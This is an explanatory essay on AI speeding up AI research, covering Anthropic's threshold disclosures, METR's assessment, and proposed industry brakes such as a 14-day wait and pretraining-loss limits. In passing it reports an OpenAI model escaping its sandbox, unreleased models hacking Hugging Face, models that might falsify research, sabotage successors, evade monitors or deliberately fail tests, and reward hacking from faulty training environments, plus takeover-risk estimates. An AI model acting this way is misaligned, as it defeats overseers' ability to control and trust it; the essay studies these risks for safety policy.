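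Anthropic's position on its own threshold changed within nine months. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence. It said that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

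By August, Anthropic had stopped relying on the lack of full automation. Instead, it wrote in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The private version of the August report was less reassuring. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That complaint is fair, because a factor of 1.2 is also less than two, and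 readers of the public report could not have told how close the company was.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In the first week of November, the company warned in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models in use on 15 July had plausibly already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told investors that the company had met it.

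The last two statements can both be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic's expectations were about models after Mythos 5.2. But if METR is right about July, the company may have been past its threshold for almost four months before saying so. Anthropic had no clear date on which to declare the crossing, because its estimate was so close to 2 that small changes in method could move it above or below that number.

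### Had the threshold already been crossed?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had reached the threshold before the company announced it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that METR had found a doubling and thought AI explained most of it, which appeared to satisfy the policy's conditions on both speed and cause.

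Her reading of the cause is sound, because METR's estimate of 80% easily meets the policy's loose test of causation, and even half would probably be enough. Whether Anthropic met the speed condition is less certain. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, but METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, and that period may have been slow for Anthropic. The condition also depends on whether capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.7, as METR's two central figures imply, Anthropic was a little short of doubling it in October.

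This shortfall is much smaller than the error in the estimates, and it would soon disappear if progress kept accelerating. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Since the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, declaring the threshold met was reasonable. Waiting for a clearer measurement would have defeated the purpose of including forecasts in the policy.

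Anthropic's October pace would count as dramatic under its own policy and would probably cross Google's acceleration level, which requires progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. A doubling, or even METR's upper figure of 3, is well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of "Critical", so OpenAI could continue at that pace unless it also had a superhuman research agent.

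### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra thinks the doubling matters more than it first appears, because AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two to produce it. She treats training compute and better algorithms as the two main sources of a model's capability. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the rate turns ninefold annual growth into 81-fold growth. If training compute still triples each year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times their old exponential rate. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast.

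Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the requirement grows over time. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold, meaning that researchers would have to think, read and type ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

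She then asks what happens if the process compounds, with better models making researchers faster still, so that the next models arrive sooner and bring a larger speed-up. What she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also used METR's findings and estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

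The estimate of tenfold labour is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. It is weak confirmation, though, because one number comes from a very simple model with several guessed inputs and the other from emoji reactions. Staff had reported large gains before, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour.

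Tadepalli at first endorsed a similar interpretation of METR's findings, then changed his mind. He now thinks that a large part of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so it would be odd if Anthropic's experimental compute had stayed on its old trend. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution did not change.

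In Cotra's simple model, a ninefold increase in labour becomes a 4.5-fold one if experimental compute has doubled relative to its trend. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it has, so Tadepalli's explanation is also a guess. Even if that explanation is right, AI may still have contributed by making researchers better at using chips for experiments, which gives a company a reason to buy more of them.

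His other main objection is that such large gains have implications few researchers would accept. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% follows from the earlier square-root rule, under which a team cut to a fiftieth of its size still does a seventh of the work. If output were proportional to headcount, the figure would be 86%, which is still hard to believe. The OpenAI survey suggests a far smaller gain, and in Greenblatt's model a 1.3-fold gain in researchers' speed raises overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be somewhat higher. But the survey covers a different company and measures the gain over an AI model that was already good, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's gain was small.

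Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose recent Gemini models have largely caught up with its rivals' public models even though its research seems less automated than Anthropic's. If AI-led research were already decisive, Google should have fallen further behind. This counts against the idea that an early lead in automation determines which company wins, though he accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI may have better models they haven't released.

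Even if Cotra is right about the present, the extrapolation needs two further steps. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. Tom Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. The second question depends on whether the loop can sustain itself with fixed computing power, and Anthropic's computing power has been growing throughout.

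Davidson thinks the findings rule out the most pessimistic views about computing power. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace. This argument holds only if most of the speed-up came from extra labour. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also ran many more experiments, the result is compatible with a much tighter computing bottleneck, and the redacted figures matter even more.

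METR did not study the last step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think a shortage of data will hold back other fields. METR's findings don't count against that view, but they are a reason to expect faster progress in AI research itself. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was far above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had forecast for the year.

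### What would measure it better?

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Tadepalli is about how quickly Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown, a figure Anthropic could look up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how companies divide their research spending between staff and computing power, which would partly answer the question. If spending on research chips rose along with the pace of progress, outsiders would know not to credit the whole speedup to AI labour. Companies could publish the growth rate of their computing power for experiments without revealing how they train their models.

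The same proposal includes a measure of how researchers divide their time. If AI has taken over coding, researchers should spend fewer hours on it and more on choosing experiments or checking results. That shift would show the next bottleneck as well as the gain. If researchers spend as much time coding as before but produce more, AI may have expanded the work without replacing the people doing it.

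Surveys would be more informative if they asked what researchers would give up, as OpenAI's did. Tadepalli suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive, even though the two mean the same thing. A good survey would ask what researchers would give up to avoid losing AI altogether and to avoid returning to last year's model. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and finer answer options. Companies would also need to repeat the questions at fixed intervals to see whether the gain is growing.

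Another of the 14 proposed measures is how often AI systems subvert the research they are doing. It would be a poor measure of speed, but it matters because a company could be below every speed threshold and still have models that falsify results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. METR's planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power would have helped answer that. Anthropic's decision to drop the check is more regrettable than most of the redactions, because a rival could learn little about training methods from the share of computing power that goes to safety.

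None of these figures would show whether people still understand the systems they are building. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed checking this directly through comprehension audits, in which an assessor tests whether the people responsible for an AI-made change understand it. For example, the assessor might pick a recent change to the training code, ask the engineer who approved it to predict the effect of removing it, and then run the experiment. An engineer who had merely trusted an automated reviewer would probably predict badly.

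Such an audit needs no historical baseline, so it avoids the dispute over whether Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Unlike METR's index and Anthropic's speed test, it can reveal a problem even when progress continues at an ordinary pace. It would also let outsiders check Anthropic's warning to investors that it may lose visibility across some of its processes.

The method has some difficulties. Engineers could prepare with explanations written by the same AI that made the change, so the assessor would have to test their predictions, not just their explanations. A small sample could miss an important change, particularly if a misaligned model had hidden it. It's also unclear how much understanding is enough, since no engineer at a large software company understands all of its code. Comparing results over time would partly avoid that problem. If engineers could predict the effects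 of most sampled changes one year and only a minority the next, the company would have strong evidence that its oversight was weakening, even if it didn't know how much understanding was safe.

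## What are companies doing to stop short of full recursive self-improvement?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work in 2026, and leaders of both companies have proposed wider limits that are not yet in force. OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Anthropic postponed its next large training run and will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones. Neither company's leaders rule out recursive self-improvement altogether in these proposals.

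### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment where a model can act without reaching outside systems.

OpenAI's leaders later gave a different date. In an essay of 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear whether OpenAI paused once or twice.

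Either way, OpenAI stopped training because of something its model did, and a written policy alone can't show that a company would do so. But OpenAI was responding to a security failure, not to a measurement of how much AI was speeding up its research. Self-improvement could accelerate for months without a model breaking containment, and a company that stops only after a visible failure would keep training.

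### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic announced several measures twenty days after telling investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps towards voluntarily following rules he would like to see in law, and hopes to formalise them over time. The measures go beyond Anthropic's written policy, which requires a delay only under certain conditions about rivals, but they are also easier to withdraw than that policy.

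Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would postpone the run further if necessary.

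This delays when the next model can start contributing to research, but probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their training methods in the meantime, so the January run may produce a better model than the November run would have.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, and moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The release pause does the least to limit RSI, because the company's own researchers can still use the new models, and chips that would have served the public can be used for other work.

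### What the 14-day wait forbids and allows

The waiting period is the only one of these measures that acts directly on the self-improvement loop. According to Lotz, after training each new model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models.

Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on 1 March. Its researchers should then wait until 15 March before asking the model to design experiments on better training methods, write the code for its successor's training run or generate practice tasks for that successor.

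Under that wording, staff can still test the new model during those two weeks and use it for safety or security research. They can also keep doing capabilities research themselves, with help from all their older models. They can immediately start using a cheaper model that doesn't advance the frontier.

Some cases are harder to judge. A tool that finds bugs in training code makes training both safer and faster, so someone has to decide which kind of research it is. Developers also save working versions of a model during training, and a waiting period that starts when training ends might not stop researchers from using a version saved the week before. Anthropic would have to settle these questions internally, along with which models advance the frontier.

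### Why a delay slows compounding

An improvement in AI can contribute to later improvements only once it is used in the next round of research, so a longer delay before that use slows the compounding, as in Burtsev's model. A fixed delay adds the same number of days to every round, which slows fast rounds proportionally more than slow ones.

If a company does nothing towards its next model during the wait, it can complete this many rounds in a year:

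| Length of a round without a wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two months | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters at a pace of two models a year, but it halves the number of rounds at a pace of one every two weeks. The wait also rules out the most extreme result of the simple growth model, infinite progress within a few years. If every model must wait 14 days before helping with the next, a chain of models can have at most 26 steps in a year. The maximum falls to six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A company could still make very large jumps, because the wait doesn't limit the size of each step.

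The effect is smaller than the table shows, because the older models keep working during the wait. If the new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, the old model takes 14 days to do what the new one would have done in 11.7, so the company loses a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses seven days. The rule therefore delays a company more when a new model is a bigger advance, which is good for a safety rule, but the loss can never exceed 14 days per model.

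### Is 14 days enough?

Amodei evidently doesn't think 14 days is enough. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Lotz writes that Amodei calls the voluntary version a small first step. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also describes the 14 days as a rule for Anthropic's own most advanced models.

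The longer period, 90 days rather than 14, gives outside reviewers a more realistic amount of time. METR's team spent 78 days inside Anthropic this autumn, and its review of the company's August risk report took more than two months to appear. Two weeks is long enough to run automated tests and for Anthropic's own staff to look into the most worrying results. It is too short for an independent team to learn how the model behaves over weeks of real research work, which is where a model that sabotages its successor would do the damage.

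The reported rule sets a number of days to wait but no test that the model must pass afterward, so the rule alone would let a poorly understood model start work on day 15. Anthropic already reviews models before internal deployment, and it could hold a model back for longer if that review found something serious.

The 14-day wait is best understood as a trial. Anthropic will learn whether it can keep capabilities research separate from safety research inside one company, and whether engineers respect the boundary when it keeps them from using their best tool. Lawmakers would need answers to both questions. A company that waited 90 days on its own would give its rivals that much time to catch up, which is probably the main reason Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than Anthropic has set for itself.

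### Pachocki's proposal and pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers to limit how capable models become until people understand them better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he proposes measuring capability by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining.

To calculate the loss, researchers give the model text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.11 if that probability is 90%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next piece. It is 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

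Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict (or equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. If so, loss should track the source of a model's abilities, however its developer later uses them.

OpenAI released its own figures with the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models scored below 0.8. These numbers are losses, or logarithms of perplexity. Press coverage calls them perplexities, but perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

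In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year. If the industry had agreed on a limit 0.05 below the loss of its best model, OpenAI would have needed more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but would need about four months at the new rate.

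The data cover 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so they mainly show how well the models predict OpenAI's code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One such milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki does not name the first limit or say when it should begin.

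Unlike the 14-day wait, this limit would have no expiry date, so a company that made no progress in monitoring its models would have to stay below it indefinitely. But no one is committed to anything until somebody chooses a level and a milestone.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore apply a limit before the model becomes a working agent.

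Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A limit on loss would catch algorithmic improvements to pretraining that a limit on computing power would miss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

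Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't register what models learn in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He uses OpenAI's own models to show this, scoring them on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

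The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

OpenAI's curve supports him over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its reasoning models.

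Kaplan is also concerned about cheating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability never writes it and has infinite loss on any test that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not notice a subtler one. Some changes would also be hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once.

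Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the scoring program accepts, so a mistake in the scoring can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss alone could make models less safe at the same level of capability.

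All three objections are sound, but they apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki asked for "other measurements" as well. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project note that Pachocki had already listed the neglect of later training among four problems with the idea. The other three were that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan agrees that the figures are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

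Their own objection is more serious for RSI. They think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. A company could then meet OpenAI's leading indicator for "Critical" without any change in its pretraining loss.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that he sees these measures as compatible with Amodei's waiting period.

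These measures track the danger more directly than loss does. A test of whether a model can get past its monitors bears directly on whether people can still supervise it, and Anthropic's own threshold concerns the speed of AI research. But they are harder to measure precisely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on one assumption about the difficulty of tasks, so a limit of 2 would lead to a dispute about method every time a company approached it. A model that has learned to recognise tests might also deliberately fail a test of evasion, whereas loss can be measured without the model's cooperation.

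Combining the two companies' preferred measures makes more sense than using either alone. Loss could give an early warning during pretraining, and tests of the finished model could catch what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative, so Kaplan's list is progress.

Any such limit would leave companies with improvements they had discovered but not used, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while a limit holds, somebody could leak or steal them, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, so the overhang could grow fast. Waiting periods also create an overhang, because a capable model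 sits unused, but the overhang from a 14-day wait is small.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party decides who has complied. An overhang does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and a limit that companies lift gradually may never produce a rush. Larsen and colleagues would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also covered research on pretraining algorithms. That would address the cause of the overhang, but companies would have to restrict what their researchers study, which is far harder to check than a loss figure.

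### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A shared limit would also need figures from other developers. Mowshowitz called on Google and the remaining frontier companies to publish their losses. He would accept numbers that can't yet be compared across companies, because the trend within each company matters most at first.

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent to a brake is its requirement for a safety case before a model is used internally at large scale. Preparing the case could delay the model's use in research, but the rule sets no minimum wait or maximum pace.

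The priorities that METR found in Meta's and xAI's policies in 2025 don't limit the speed of AI research, though METR's comparison is too old to show what either company does now.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

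They give no number for that threshold and don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They leave it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. That is a fair question for the public, but an engineer at OpenAI could not use the answer to decide whether next month's training run may go ahead.

A ceiling on capability would stop a company at a set level however fast its research runs, whereas a company that waits 14 or 90 days between models can still eventually reach any level. The ceiling's weak point is the provision that limits may rise with human abilities. If people count as more able because they have better AI to help them, each new model could help justify a higher limit for the next.

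### What each leader rules out

Kaplan gives the plainest prohibition: "Given our uncertainties about alignment, we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." This does not rule out RSI with oversight. He also bases the prohibition on present uncertainties, so it might lapse if researchers resolved them.

Amodei wants speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which Lotz explains as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely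 more than he argues for it. Amodei's case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that belief.

Pachocki objects to going too fast. His September essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), has a section titled "Pacing RSI", and his November proposal would let capabilities grow once monitoring had caught up. Altman and Brockman rule out an outcome rather than a method, saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

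A company could satisfy the wording of all three statements while AI made the decisions. For example, AI could design and train every new model, and a committee of people could read a report and approve each one. Kaplan's wording would allow this if the committee's approval counts as oversight, Amodei's if it counts as guidance, and Altman and Brockman's if it keeps people in control. Conitzer expects people to start deferring to such systems before long, and if the committee always deferred, AI would be making the decisions.

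## Why do companies want to be months ahead of their rivals?

A company's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. A six-week delay matters little if the nearest rival is a year behind, but the company may lose first place if the rival is a month behind. People who think a lead is good for safety, especially Anthropic's leaders, believe that a careful company in front can slow down without losing its place and that rivals copy its good practices. They also believe that safety researchers need the strongest models, and that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

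A lead is also worth a lot of money. According to an argument Willison (2026) posted on his blog in June, a company recovers a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Companies would therefore want to be ahead even if all the safety arguments were wrong.

### Time to stop

The simplest safety argument is that a lead gives a company time to work on safety without falling behind. Suppose a developer has a model that could take over most AI research, and its closest rival is four months behind. The developer can stop making its models more capable, spend three months learning to control the one it has, and then resume while still a month ahead. A company that started level with its rivals would be three months behind after the same pause.

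Anthropic's written policy contains a narrow form of this idea, since it requires the company to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) thinks the company's behaviour reveals a bolder plan, in which Anthropic would hurry to build the strongest AI it believes it can control, stop there to "burn its lead on alignment research", and then let self-improvement proceed. Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

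Anthropic has given up parts of its lead before, but by delaying products rather than stopping research. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025, Amodei said that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure whether the technology was safe. In a larger case, described in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but until June gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

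The Mythos delay shows how a lead over rivals can give defenders more time. The delay would have helped them much less if a rival had been about to release a similar model.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure makes others adopt them. He uses recruiting as an example. Many of the people who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

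Amodei thinks this works better for the leading company, which can push the others harder to improve. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that a company can have some of the same influence without leading.

The spread of frontier safety policies is good evidence that companies adopt each other's safety practices. Many companies followed Anthropic in adopting such a policy, although METR and the Seoul summit also encouraged them to. Even CA23 credits Anthropic with probably having improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

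It is much less clear that a company has to be ahead to set an example. Anthropic published its loss curve in response to OpenAI's, although OpenAI's best public model was no better than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races for the lead, it pushes its rivals to hurry as well as to improve their standards. If Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, as he believes, the improvement isn't worth the added haste, especially since a company can encourage the same improvement from second place.

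Anthropic has sometimes taken a stronger position than Amodei's essay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, including one about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled this better. The recruiting argument supports being good enough to attract people whom rivals also want, which doesn't require being months ahead.

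### Studying the strongest models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in highly capable systems, so researchers would have to work with such systems to study them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks that researchers could have learned little from weak models. He writes that because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

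In 2023, the argument was a reason to build stronger models. If today's models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers can learn a great deal without anything more capable, and the argument now favours slowing down, as Amodei proposes. Stronger models might still reveal new kinds of failure, but a company doesn't need to be months ahead to do this research, because several companies have strong enough models.

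### Democracies first

In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a January 2025 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most scientific fields by 2027. They urged the incoming administration to secure a historic advantage for the United States and its allies. Later that year, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic adds that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

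Recent discoveries in cryptography show why a national lead might matter. In early December 2026, the US government and several technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption after AI models found weaknesses in current methods. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. That lead gives defenders some time to switch before hostile governments or criminals can make the same discoveries.

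However, this argument supports a national lead, not a lead for any one company. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer and Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped, the United States would still be six months ahead. To justify beating OpenAI, Anthropic also has to believe that it would handle powerful AI better than OpenAI.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly itself, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The conclusion depends on the difference between two guesses, and every company can make them in its own favour. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found similar reasoning in an earlier essay by Amodei.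 He read the essay as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

### Plans for leads of different lengths

How useful a lead is depends on its length and on who is willing to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts responses to misaligned AI by how much political will they need and how much time for safety work they provide. A table by Charbel Raphael combines the probability of each scenario with the risk that misaligned AI would then take over:

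| Plan | Who acts, and with how much time | Probability of the scenario | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally for about 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with little support | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

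Together these figures give an overall takeover risk of about 38%, more than half of it from Plan D. Going from Plan C to Plan B, or from months of time to years, lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. Going from Plan D to Plan C, where the company's leaders decide to use their lead for safety work, lowers it by 25 points. These figures are judgements, and the scenarios differ in more than time. But they suggest that a lead does little to reduce the risk unless the company's leaders use it for safety work.

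*Ten people on the inside* argues that in a world like Plan D, a handful of thoughtful safety staff with a minimal budget could still reduce the risk substantially, and that outside researchers could help by producing work the staff can use directly. But the staff can't decide to stop development, however far ahead their company is.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a detailed version of Plan C for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company should keep improving its models until they can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, and then pause. If it paused earlier, its AI would be less useful for safety research, and if it went further, it would have to manage systems that are harder to control. A company with an unusually large lead could pause sooner.

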